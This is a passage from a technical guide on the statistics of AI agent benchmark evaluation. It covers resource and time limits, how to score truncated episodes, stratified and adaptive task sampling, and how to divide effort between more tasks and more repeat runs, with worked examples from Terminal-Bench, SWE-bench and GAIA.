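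One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some LLMs start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Others implement the calculations with Python's standard library, which works under either a tight or a generous limit. A generous limit therefore helps the first group more, so a comparison between the two groups depends on how much memory the evaluator provides.

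Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount of resources and the kill limit separately, and set them so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a kill limit of 3x reasonable because that removes most of the spurious crashes without giving agents much extra help. The effect of that help on scores wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.40), but it may not be zero. Scores across the moderate range of settings differed by almost 2 points, which can be enough to change leaderboard rankings.

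The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points, measured on 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

### Time limits

Under a time limit, an agent's score depends partly on the server's speed. In five minutes, a server can produce 15,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 30,000 at 100. A busy server can lower the score even if the model behaves the same way. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured this formally.

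Evaluators can't freely change a time limit and keep their scores comparable. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why the maintainers removed a top-ranked entry from OpenBlock Labs. The company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, which lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on 3 and left 2 unchanged. The agent regained first place when the company resubmitted it with the correct limits, but nobody could have known it would from the original score.

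Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports higher scores on Terminal-Bench under looser conditions. The model scored 82% on version 2.0 with the standard time limits and a budget of a million tokens per task and 32,000 per response. With a four-hour limit and the repairs from version 2.1, it scored 92.1%. GPT-5.4, in a different scaffold, rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Because the time limit and the repairs changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the repairs also concerned resources, as Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks in version 2.0 whose resource budgets were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

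The limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0 come from Anthropic's calibration method. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than agents should need, then chose limits that would not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has also shown agents their time limit, so changing it can change how an agent plans its work.

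With the timeouts mostly gone, the remaining errors are largely refusals and responses that exceed the output cap. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble staying within the cap. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running times varied widely. The maintainers think a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might help, but they had not enabled it.

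On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Sonnet 5 solved 12.4% of tasks and Opus 5 solved 53.9%. Heavy token use alone can't explain the difference, because Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion tokens and solved 61.8%. These token totals cover the whole run and probably consist mostly of conversation that the scaffold resent, so they are little help in estimating how many responses reached the cap. Rerunning Sonnet 5 with the larger setting would show how much the cap lowered its score.

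### Scoring an episode that did not finish

Suppose a terse agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and never reaches a limit. A wordier agent solves 54, fails 26 and runs out of tokens on the other 20. The wordier agent's score depends on how the evaluator treats those 20 episodes.

| Treatment of the 20 episodes | Result for the wordier agent |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 54/100 = 54% |
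| Exclude them | 54/80 = 67.5% |
| Rerun them with the same cap, and 4 succeed | 58/100 = 58% |
| Rerun them with a larger cap, and 9 succeed | 63/100 = 63% |
| Report them separately | 54% solved, 26% failed, 20% unfinished |

Two of these rules put the wordier agent ahead of the terse one, and two put it behind.

As with step caps, counting unfinished episodes as failures is right when the limit is part of the task. If the evaluator chose the limit only to control costs, this rule underestimates what the agent can do.

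Exclusion assumes that the agent would have solved the unfinished tasks at the same rate as the others, which in the example means 13.5 of the 20. This is usually too optimistic, because hard tasks tend to need longer responses. In *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of problems about graphs, 0.5% of responses to easy problems and 2.1% of responses to hard ones reached the cap. Exclusion also raises the score of an agent that never finishes the tasks it finds difficult. With Anthropic's 1x setting, exclusion would have removed many crashed episodes that were going to fail anyway.

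In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding agents, Qwen3.8-27B working without a manager scored 66.8% with a cap of 128,000 tokens when attempts without valid code counted as failures. Increasing the cap to 250,000 raised the score to 70.0%. Scoring only the attempts that produced code, instead of increasing the cap, gave 71.8%. Many responses that reached the cap already contained a complete solution, so a scoring program should check for one before recording a failure.

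Rerunning only the failed episodes can inflate a score, whichever limit ended them. Xu and colleagues measured this in a pilot with two weaker configurations, which succeeded in 127 of 192 first attempts (66.1%). Repeating only the 65 failures under identical conditions recovered 16 of them and raised the score to 74.5%, whereas repeating all 192 gave 67.7%. The researchers also repeated all 192 with a larger cap of 4,096 tokens, which gave 73.4%. The fair estimate of the larger cap's benefit is therefore 5.7 points, the difference between the two full reruns. Keeping the original successes and rerunning only the failures at the larger cap would have given 80.2%.

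Reporting unfinished episodes separately preserves the most information. Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, plots each episode as a pass, a fail or an error. A leaderboard still needs one number, so a good compromise is to count unfinished episodes as failures and print their share beside the score. Readers can then work out that the wordier agent's score could have been between 54% and 74%. It is reasonable to rerun episodes interrupted by a provider outage unrelated to the agent, as long as the evaluator writes the rule before seeing the results.

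### Checking whether a limit affected the score

The stop reason is the most direct evidence that the cap cut a response off. Many services return "length" when a response reaches its cap. Verma recommends reporting the cap, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap and the stopping conditions. For reasoning models, the record should also separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens where possible.

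The response lengths used to judge a token cap must come from all episodes, including failed ones. ToolBottleneckBench's scaffold ended any episode with a response longer than its cap of 1,024 tokens, so no successful episode could contain one. In the successful episodes, the median response had 152 tokens and 99% had no more than 476, but these figures don't show whether the cap was high enough for the other episodes.

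For agents, the share of truncated episodes matters more than the share of truncated responses. If each response has a chance $q$ of reaching the cap and one such response ends the episode, an episode of $n$ responses gets cut short with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

assuming the responses are independent. A rate of 1% per response looks harmless, but over 40 responses it ends a third of all episodes.

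Evaluators should calculate the share of truncated episodes for each model, since an average can hide large differences. With the large menu, ToolBottleneckBench's configurations had 13.6% of their episodes truncated on average, but individual rates ranged from zero to 67.4%. *GTA* reports that 1.2% of responses were truncated overall and concludes that this can't account for the gaps between the systems it compares. That is convincing for the easy problems, where the gap was 7.0 points. On the hard problems, the gap was 3.8 points and 2.1% of responses were truncated. If that rate is an average over several systems, one of them could have had enough truncated responses to explain much of the gap.

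Finally, the evaluator can double the cap on a sample of tasks and rerun every model on the whole sample. A stable score is reassuring only if truncation is also close to zero. In Verma's experiment, doubling the cap from 64 to 128 tokens added less than 3 points, but two more doublings added another 87. Xu and colleagues required a truncation rate below 5% at the higher cap before treating the result as free of truncation, but quadrupling the cap did not bring the rate that low.

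If many responses still reach the doubled cap, the evaluator should keep raising it, while checking that agents don't start reaching the whole-episode limit instead.

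## Choosing a stratified sample of episodes

When an evaluator can't run every task, a stratified sample gives a score that varies less than one from a simple random sample if the agent's success rate differs between difficulty levels or topics. If the rates are nearly equal, stratifying barely reduces the variance.

### Three ways to draw 100 tasks

Suppose a large benchmark labels 40% of its tasks easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. An agent solves 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is 58%. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and can pay for 100 episodes, each on a different task.

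In a *simple random sample*, every possible set of 100 tasks is equally likely. The sample contains 40 easy tasks on average, but one draw might well have 46, which would inflate the agent's score.

A *stratified sample* rules out such draws. The evaluator divides the tasks into groups called strata and draws a fixed number at random from each. Let $W_h$ be the share of the benchmark's tasks in stratum $h$, and $\bar y_h$ the agent's success rate on the $n_h$ tasks drawn from it. The estimated score and its variance are

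$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h},$$

where $S_h^2$ is the variance of a single result in the stratum. For results of 0 or 1 this is $p_h(1-p_h)$, with $p_h$ the agent's true success rate there.

The evaluator must decide how many tasks to take from each stratum. *Proportional allocation* copies the benchmark's mix, so $n_h = nW_h$. *Neyman allocation* makes $n_h$ proportional to $W_hS_h$, which moves episodes toward strata where the results vary more. For a fixed number of episodes, this gives the smallest possible variance, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains.

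| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 40 | about 40 | about 20 | 4.9 |
| Equal numbers | 33 | 33 | 34 | 4.2 |
| Proportional | 40 | 40 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Neyman | 32 | 52 | 16 | 3.8 |

The improvement from 4.9 to 3.9 comes from splitting the variance of a single result into a part within strata and a part between them:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h) + \sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2.$$

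In the example, the total variance of 0.2436 is the sum of 0.1540 within strata and 0.0896 between strata. Proportional sampling removes the between-strata part from the error, so a simple random sample would need about 158 episodes to be as precise as a proportional sample of 100.

Neyman allocation adds little here because the standard deviation of a pass/fail result changes slowly with the success rate. It is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and still 0.4 at 20% or 80%. Proportional allocation is therefore a good default, unless the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails in one large stratum.

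Now suppose the agent solves 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The overall rate is still 58%, but the variance between strata has shrunk to 0.0005. All three methods now have a standard error of 4.9 points, with differences of less than a hundredth of a point.

An evaluator who has already run a simple random sample can still get most of the gain from stratification by calculating the success rate in each stratum and weighting each rate by $W_h$. In the first example, this *post-stratification* lowers the standard error to about 4.0 points.

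### Weights for unequal samples

The plain average of all the results equals the weighted estimate only under proportional allocation. If the evaluator in the example ran equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks and simply counted successes, the agent would score about 50% on average instead of 58%. Running more episodes would not fix this. The evaluator has to weight each stratum's success rate by the stratum's share of the benchmark, or equivalently weight each episode by the inverse of its task's chance of selection. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces the inverse weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

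*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) sampled 50 of 238 eligible tasks, taking 20, 20 and 10 from the three levels to match the full benchmark's 2:2:1 ratio. The eligible tasks had a slightly different mix of levels, so the researchers used sampling weights to estimate performance on all 238.

A paper may describe its sample as proportional when it isn't. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2026) compares its framework for small language models with several others on 165 questions from GAIA. It describes the sample as proportional to GAIA's three difficulty levels, but the sample doesn't match the level counts in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The table also includes the public validation set, whose level counts appear in *Agent KB* (2025).

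| Set of questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 466 GAIA questions | 146 (31%) | 245 (53%) | 75 (16%) |
| Public validation set, 165 questions | 53 (32%) | 86 (52%) | 26 (16%) |
| EffGen's sample, 165 questions | 66 (40%) | 58 (35%) | 41 (25%) |

A proportional sample of 165 would have 52, 87 and 26 questions at levels 1, 2 and 3, almost exactly the mix of the validation set. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives GAIA's total as 450 instead of 466, but removing 16 questions could not lower level 2's share from 53% to 35%. EffGen also reports more questions at levels 1 and 3 than the validation set contains. Unless the reported counts or levels are wrong, at least 28 of EffGen's questions must come from the 300 whose answers Mialon and colleagues withheld for the leaderboard.

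The effect on the score is smaller than the table suggests. EffGen's sample has about 9 percentage points too much of level 1, 17 too little of level 2 and 9 too much of level 3. If an agent's success rates at the three levels are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, an unweighted average is too high by roughly

$$0.087\,(p_1 - 2p_2 + p_3),$$

which is zero when the level 2 rate lies halfway between the other two. In Mialon and colleagues' early tests, GPT-4 with plugins solved 30.3%, 9.7% and 0% of the questions at the three levels. That would give 14.6% with GAIA's mix and 15.5% with EffGen's. The frameworks in the EffGen paper all faced the same questions, so the mix gives none of them an easier test. It matters when a reader sets EffGen's score beside a GAIA score from elsewhere, and reweighting the three level scores would remove the problem.

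### Sampling from a finite benchmark

When a sample includes a large share of the benchmark's tasks, the formulas above overstate the error in benchmark accuracy. For a simple random sample of $n$ tasks out of $N$, with one episode each, the variance of the estimated benchmark accuracy is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}.$$

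The factor in brackets, the *finite population correction*, applies only to the between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$, because the agent's results can vary between runs even when every task is included. In a stratified sample, the correction applies within each stratum, using that stratum's $n_h$ and $N_h$.

Textbook survey formulas usually apply the correction to the whole variance because they treat a household's answer as fixed. An agent's result on the same task can vary between runs, so the correction should apply only to the variance between tasks. In the five runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks described earlier, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. For a random sample of 40 of those tasks, the standard error is 6.8 points without the correction and 5.4 with it. Applying the correction to both parts of the variance would give 5.0, which is too low.

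For generalized accuracy, the evaluator should leave the correction out, and the standard error stays at 6.8.

### Choosing the strata

Good strata separate the tasks an agent will probably solve from the ones it probably won't. Evaluators usually start with the benchmark's published difficulty levels or topics. GAIA's levels are based on the number of steps and tools that human annotators used. They account for about 10% of the variance of a single result for GPT-4 with plugins, so a proportional sample would reduce the standard error by about 5%. They account for less than 1% for the human annotators, who scored 94%, 92% and 87% on the three levels, so the usefulness of a label depends on who is being tested.

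Past results usually predict success better than published labels do. If earlier agents have attempted every task, the evaluator can sort the tasks by how often those agents succeeded and divide the list into strata. Otherwise, the evaluator can use results from a smaller model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a model with 2 billion parameters to plan a test of one with 9 billion on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions. Proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91% of its value under simple random sampling. Neyman allocation, with variances estimated from the small model's results, reduced it to 84%, which lowers the typical error by less than a tenth. Agent tasks may give different results, because this test used single questions without tools.

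Some evaluators stratify mainly for coverage. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) planned to run each of 36 combinations of model, framework and protocol on 300 of the 2,350 tasks in Mind2Web, a set of website tasks. The stated reason for stratifying was to include different domains and levels of complexity. Stratifying for coverage is sensible if the evaluator wants to report on each domain, but it doesn't ensure a smaller standard error for the overall score.

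Stratifying by several labels at once quickly produces tiny strata. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* divided its 238 tasks into 28 strata by kind of computation, so its sample averaged fewer than two tasks per stratum. A stratum with one sampled task still contributes to the estimate, but the evaluator can't calculate a variance from a single result. Evaluators usually merge similar strata until each has at least two sampled tasks, and preferably more.

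The same study then drew 3,000 random subsets within its strata and kept the one whose running times best matched those of all 238 tasks. This probably made the sample more representative, since the running times came from a reference program, not the agents. But a subset chosen as the best of 3,000 is no longer an ordinary random draw, so the variance formula above applies only roughly.

Neyman allocation also has a problem with small samples, because the evaluator has to estimate $S_h$ before using it. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, first runs 5% of each stratum as a pilot and then distributes the remaining budget according to the variances it finds. This is reasonable for strata with thousands of questions. In an agent benchmark with 40 tasks per stratum, the pilot would be two tasks. If the agent's success rate is 50%, the two results will match half the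 time. The estimated variance will then be zero, and the stratum that most needs more episodes will get no further ones.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* reports that Cai and Rafi showed in 2024 that Neyman allocation estimated from a small pilot can be less efficient than balanced allocation. One solution is to keep updating the variance estimates, as the method in *TS-Neyman* does. It draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then gives the next episode to the stratum where it would reduce the error most under those draws. A stratum with few results has a wide distribution, so it keeps receiving some episodes. For most agent evaluations, proportional allocation is simpler and nearly as good.

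### Strata based on an agent under test

Defining strata by one agent's results can bias a comparison that includes that agent. Suppose agents A and B each solve 80% of a benchmark, each agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, and their failures are unrelated. To balance the sample for difficulty, an evaluator draws half of it from tasks A solved and half from tasks A failed. A will score 50% and B about 80%. Weighting the strata by their shares of the benchmark, 0.8 and 0.2, would return A's score to 80% and leave B's at about 80%, but evaluators who balance a sample for difficulty often report the unweighted average.

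*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests whether command-line agents adapt when their environment changes, for example when a familiar command stops working. The researchers built pairs of tasks, one original and one changed, and sampled 140, 118 and 87 pairs from three sources. Each pair had five tags: the difficulty of the original task, the extra difficulty caused by the change, how plausible the change was, how faithfully the pipeline had implemented it, and the type of change. The researchers sampled from combinations of these tags instead of balancing each tag separately.

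Joint sampling prevents a hidden imbalance, such as all the implausible changes being on easy tasks. But the first four tags have three values each, which makes 81 combinations before counting the type of change. With 87 to 140 pairs in each set, many combinations can have only one pair or none.

The researchers used results from GPT-5.4-mini, one of the seven models tested, to help define the two difficulty tags. They added a second, weaker model, Ministral-14B, because GPT-5.4-mini solved many of the easiest source's original tasks every time, so its results alone could not separate those tasks. On the hardest source, GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3 points when the environment changed, more than any other model. Part of that loss could come from the selection, since the sample deliberately included pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini or Ministral-14B had done much worse after the change. Repeating the analysis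 with strata defined only by models outside the comparison would show whether it does.

### Tasks that are related

The variance formula treats the sampled tasks as independent, but benchmarks often contain families of similar ones. Singh and colleagues' pipeline can produce several changed versions of the same original task, and an agent that can't do the original will fail them all. If tasks come in families of $m$ and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the variance is larger than the formula suggests by a factor of

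$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 100 tasks are only as informative as 33 unrelated ones.

Whether a group is a stratum or a family depends on how the tasks were chosen and what the evaluator wants to know. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a small number of software projects. An evaluator who wants to estimate accuracy on the benchmark can treat each project as a stratum and sample from all of them, which lowers the error. But if the goal is to estimate how well the agent would do on software projects in general, the projects are themselves a small sample, and taking more tasks from them doesn't reduce the error that comes from having so few projects.

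### Selecting tasks without past results

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators can choose a good subset from the task descriptions alone. It compared fourteen selection strategies, including simple random sampling, using published results from ten benchmark settings with 12 to 101 agents each. For each agent, it measured the gap between the success rates on the subset and on the full benchmark.

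*Category Partition*, the strategy closest to stratified sampling, groups tasks by properties such as software project, topic, length and whether the text contains an error trace. It then cycles through the groups, taking one task from each. With a budget of 20% of the tasks, it had the lowest median error in five of the ten settings. On SWE-bench Verified, its median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling. Running the agent GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 tasks instead of 500 reduced the cost from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points.

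Category Partition beat random sampling in seven settings and lost in three. It lost by a wide margin on a set of competitive programming problems, where its error was 13.8 points against 4.2 for random sampling. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Category Partition always selects the same subset, and the researchers compared that subset's error with the average error of 100 random draws. A few bad draws pull that average up, so a single random draw would beat it about 58% of the time. A method no better than a single random draw would therefore win at least seven of the ten settings about a third of the time.

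The advantage over random sampling was statistically significant, but the test treated each of 298 agent-benchmark pairs as a separate comparison. Because all the agents in a setting share one subset, a lucky subset counts many times. Terminal-Bench alone supplies 101 of the 298 pairs, all scored on the same 18 tasks.

Category Partition also takes too many tasks from small groups. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 groups, of which 30 contain a single task, while the five largest contain 35.4% of the benchmark. In a sample of 100 tasks, no group can supply more than two, so those five groups make up at most 10% of the sample. The researchers used the unweighted success rate on the selected tasks. The median errors at larger budgets are consistent with such a bias.

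| Benchmark and strategy | 10% of tasks | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, random | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Category Partition | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, random | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Category Partition | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The errors from random sampling shrink steadily, but Category Partition's errors stop shrinking and exceed them by the time half the benchmark has been run. Weighting each group by its size would be an obvious improvement to test. The groups themselves seem informative, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of 59 short Django tasks without an error trace and 7 of 14 long ones.

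Choosing tasks because they look difficult gives a poor estimate of the score. One strategy used a language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty, then selected the hardest tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its median error was 25.8 points. It also found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random sampling. This makes it useful for developers looking for things to fix, but the success rate on such a subset should not be reported as the agent's score.

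### Fixed and adaptive subsets in production

Teams that test the same agent every day can draw on a long history of results. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study collected 574 runs over 52 days, using the first 287 to calibrate its methods and the remaining 287 to test how well a subset of the questions could predict each run's full score.

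Several of the methods use *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each run $r$ has an ability $\theta_r$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{ri} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_r-\beta_i)}}.$$

To build the *difficulty-stratified fixed subset*, the researchers sorted the questions by estimated difficulty, divided the list into one stratum for each question they wanted, and took the question nearest the median of each stratum. They used the same questions in every later run.

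*Adaptive testing* instead chooses each question based on the answers so far. After each result, it updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the question with the largest $p_{ri}(1-p_{ri})$, the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. The raw success rate on such questions would tend toward 50% for almost any agent, so the method combines the observed results with the model's predictions for the unasked questions. A more elaborate version estimates several abilities for each run, since an agent might be good at retrieving data and poor at analyzing it.

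The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points.

| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset, stratified by difficulty | 3.37 | 2.71 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 2.81 | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

With 200 questions, the best adaptive method had a mean error of 1.03 points. The fixed subset was less accurate, but its 200 questions did about as well as 250 random ones, which had an error of 1.46. More complicated ways of choosing a fixed subset, which grouped questions with similar histories or model parameters, did worse than random sampling when the subset had 200 or more questions.

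These errors measure only the effect of leaving questions out. She and Lin took the subset's results from the same run that supplied the full score, so a subset of all 519 questions would have zero error, even though a second full run would give a different score. A team that runs only the subset also has to allow for variation between runs. If the average within-task variance were 0.05, for example, even the full score would have a standard error of about 1.0 point as an estimate of benchmark accuracy.

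The adaptive method was more accurate, but the team deployed the fixed subsets, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Adaptive testing has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, while the team's evaluation system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also has a known workload and lets developers compare results on the same questions across versions. This choice seems sensible for a team that wants quick feedback, since an error of about 1.4 points is tolerable in a daily check and saving hours of waiting matters more.

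The subsets also worked on agents they weren't calibrated for. She and Lin applied them unchanged to 299 runs of five other agent families, with different tools and frameworks. With 200 questions, the fixed subset's mean error was 1.49 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. Results within families were more mixed. In a family with 51 runs, the 200-question subset's ranking had a correlation of only 0.50 with the full benchmark's ranking, while random subsets averaged 0.62. A subset can therefore estimate scores well and still rank similar versions of an agent poorly.

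Calibration required little data. With 200 questions, subsets built from a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.45 points, compared with 1.43 for subsets built from four weeks of runs. The researchers suggest this may be because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. All of this evidence comes from one organization and one benchmark, and a newer agent might need more frequent calibration.

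### Runs that stop early

An evaluator sometimes ends up with an unplanned sample because the budget runs out or someone wants a result before the run has finished. The sample then consists of whichever tasks came first, and benchmarks often order tasks by project or topic.

In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether a partial run covers enough of the benchmark to support a comparison. The run must include at least a proportional share of each group's tasks, rounded down, and at least one task from each group. If a benchmark has groups of 50, 30 and 20 tasks and the evaluator has run 20% of them, the minimums are 10, 6 and 4. The rule prevents a decision based on a single project, but it is strict. When Huang and Shen replayed published results from SWE-bench Lite and AppWorld and stopped after a random 25% of the tasks, the sample failed the rule 99.96%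 of the time.

That figure reflects how rarely a random sample reaches the proportional share in every group, not how often it gives a wrong answer. The odds of reaching that share are roughly even in any one group, so with ten groups the chance of reaching it in all of them is only about one in a thousand. Post-stratification can correct most such shortfalls, but not when a group has no sampled tasks.

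Running the cheapest tasks first is a more serious mistake. On tau-bench, which tests agents on customer service, Huang and Shen's cheap-first order completed 25% of the tasks for 11.5% of the cost. In five comparisons, one agent was better by more than 5 points on the full data, but in four of them the cheap tasks did not show this difference. These counts are small because they come from only a handful of agents, but the result makes sense because cheap tasks tend to be short and an agent's advantage may lie in long ones. Shuffling the tasks within each stratum before the run starts makes stopping early much less harmful.

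### The same subset every time, or a new one

The evaluator can draw one subset of tasks and reuse it, or draw a new one for each evaluation. Reusing it makes comparisons between agents more precise. If the subset happens to contain unusually easy tasks, both agents benefit, and much of that luck cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. With separate draws, the variances of the two scores add. If two agents like the one in the first example were each tested on a separate proportional sample of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. Testing both on the same tasks usually reduces this error, by an amount that depends on how closely their successes and failures match.

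The disadvantage of a fixed subset is that developers gradually fit the agent to it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a prompt, and each version's score has an independent error of 3 points. The best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points better than the average. If that version scored highest because it happens to suit some of the chosen tasks, rerunning the same subset will reproduce the advantage, while a new subset would show that it doesn't extend to other tasks.

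Fixed subsets can also become outdated even if nobody tunes the agent to them. A question of medium difficulty in January may be trivial by June, and the questions it represents may not have become easier at the same rate. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any substantial change to the model, prompts or tools, and periodically running the full benchmark to check the subset's estimate. A team that replaces its subset should run at least one version of the agent on both the old and the new one so that it can distinguish changes in the agent from changes in the test.

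For a single published score, a fresh stratified draw is better because the developers can't have tuned the agent to that selection. For daily testing, a team can use a fixed subset for direct comparisons and a smaller set of newly drawn tasks to check for overfitting. If 150 tasks stay the same and 50 change each week, a score that keeps rising on the fixed tasks but not on the new ones is a sign of overfitting. With only 50 new tasks, one week's difference could easily be noise, so it is safer to look at several weeks together before acting on it.

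## Deciding how many runs to make and testing a difference

To estimate one agent's general ability, an evaluator should run it on as many different tasks as possible before repeating any. Repeated runs make a single agent's score only slightly more precise, but they can make a comparison between two agents much more precise.

### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose the evaluator can afford $B$ episodes and divides them among $n$ tasks with $T$ runs each, so that $B = nT$. The variance of the mean score is then

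$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{B}.$$

For a fixed total number of episodes, the within-task term stays the same, while the between-task term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 episodes and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. If the within-task variance is 1, ten tasks with 40 runs each give a total variance of 5/10 + 1/400 = 0.5025, and 100 tasks with four runs each give 5/100 + 1/400 = 0.0525. The standard error, the square root of this variance, is 68% smaller with 100 tasks. Running 400 tasks once each would cut it by a further 47%.

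The advantage doesn't depend much on the ratio of five. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o's between-task variance was less than half its within-task variance. At that ratio, running 100 tasks four times each would still give a standard error 61% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each. However, a single run per task can't separate the two variances, so an evaluator who also wants to know how consistent the agent is needs at least two runs of some tasks.

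Extra tasks reduce the variance of a score less if they resemble the ones already in the sample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. A conventional 95% interval, which treats the problems as unrelated, contained the score for the whole pool in only 51% of the draws from ten templates.

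Tasks from the same software project are much less alike. Using public results from 129 SWE-bench Verified submissions, Qiu found that a task's project typically explained 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, 40 tasks from two randomly chosen projects were only as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Five tasks from each of eight projects were about as informative as 40 random ones.

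### Ten runs on the same 500 tasks

Once an evaluation uses every task in a benchmark, extra budget can only go to repeat runs. These can add little, as with DeepSWE-preview's ten SWE-bench Verified runs in R2E-Gym, which averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

For generalized accuracy, the standard error after one run is $\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656/500}$, or 2.1 points. Variation between runs contributes 1.5 points. Because the squares of the two contributions add, the choice of tasks contributes $\sqrt{2.12^2-1.5^2}$, also 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces only the contribution from variation between runs.

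| Runs | Standard error for these 500 tasks (points) | Standard error for the wider task population (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Nine extra runs, or 4,500 more episodes, reduce the error for the wider population of tasks by about half a point. With 5,000 unrelated tasks of the same kind, the same total of 5,000 episodes, one per task, would have reduced the error to 0.7 points.

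### Why repeats matter more in a comparison

Testing two agents on the same tasks, a *paired comparison*, cancels much of the luck in the choice of tasks. If each agent runs $T$ times, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the agents' within-task variances and $\omega^2$ is the variance, across tasks, of the gap between their success rates. If one agent is better by the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ is zero, even if the tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

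If two agents each have between-task and within-task variances of about 0.113, like DeepSWE-preview, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, then $\omega^2$ is $2 \times 0.113 \times (1-0.9) = 0.023$, while the two within-task variances add up to 0.226. On 500 tasks, going from one run per agent to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 0.95, but reduces the standard error of a single agent's score only from 2.1 to 1.6.

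So the arguments for more tasks and for more repeats don't conflict. Repeats reduce within-task variance, which is half the total variance for one of these agents and about nine tenths of it in the comparison. New tasks are still the better choice where they are available, because they reduce both terms in the formula.

How well this works depends on how similar real models are. Wang computed the noise for pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that variation among repeated answers to the same task usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the part of the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the part due to variation among repeated answers.

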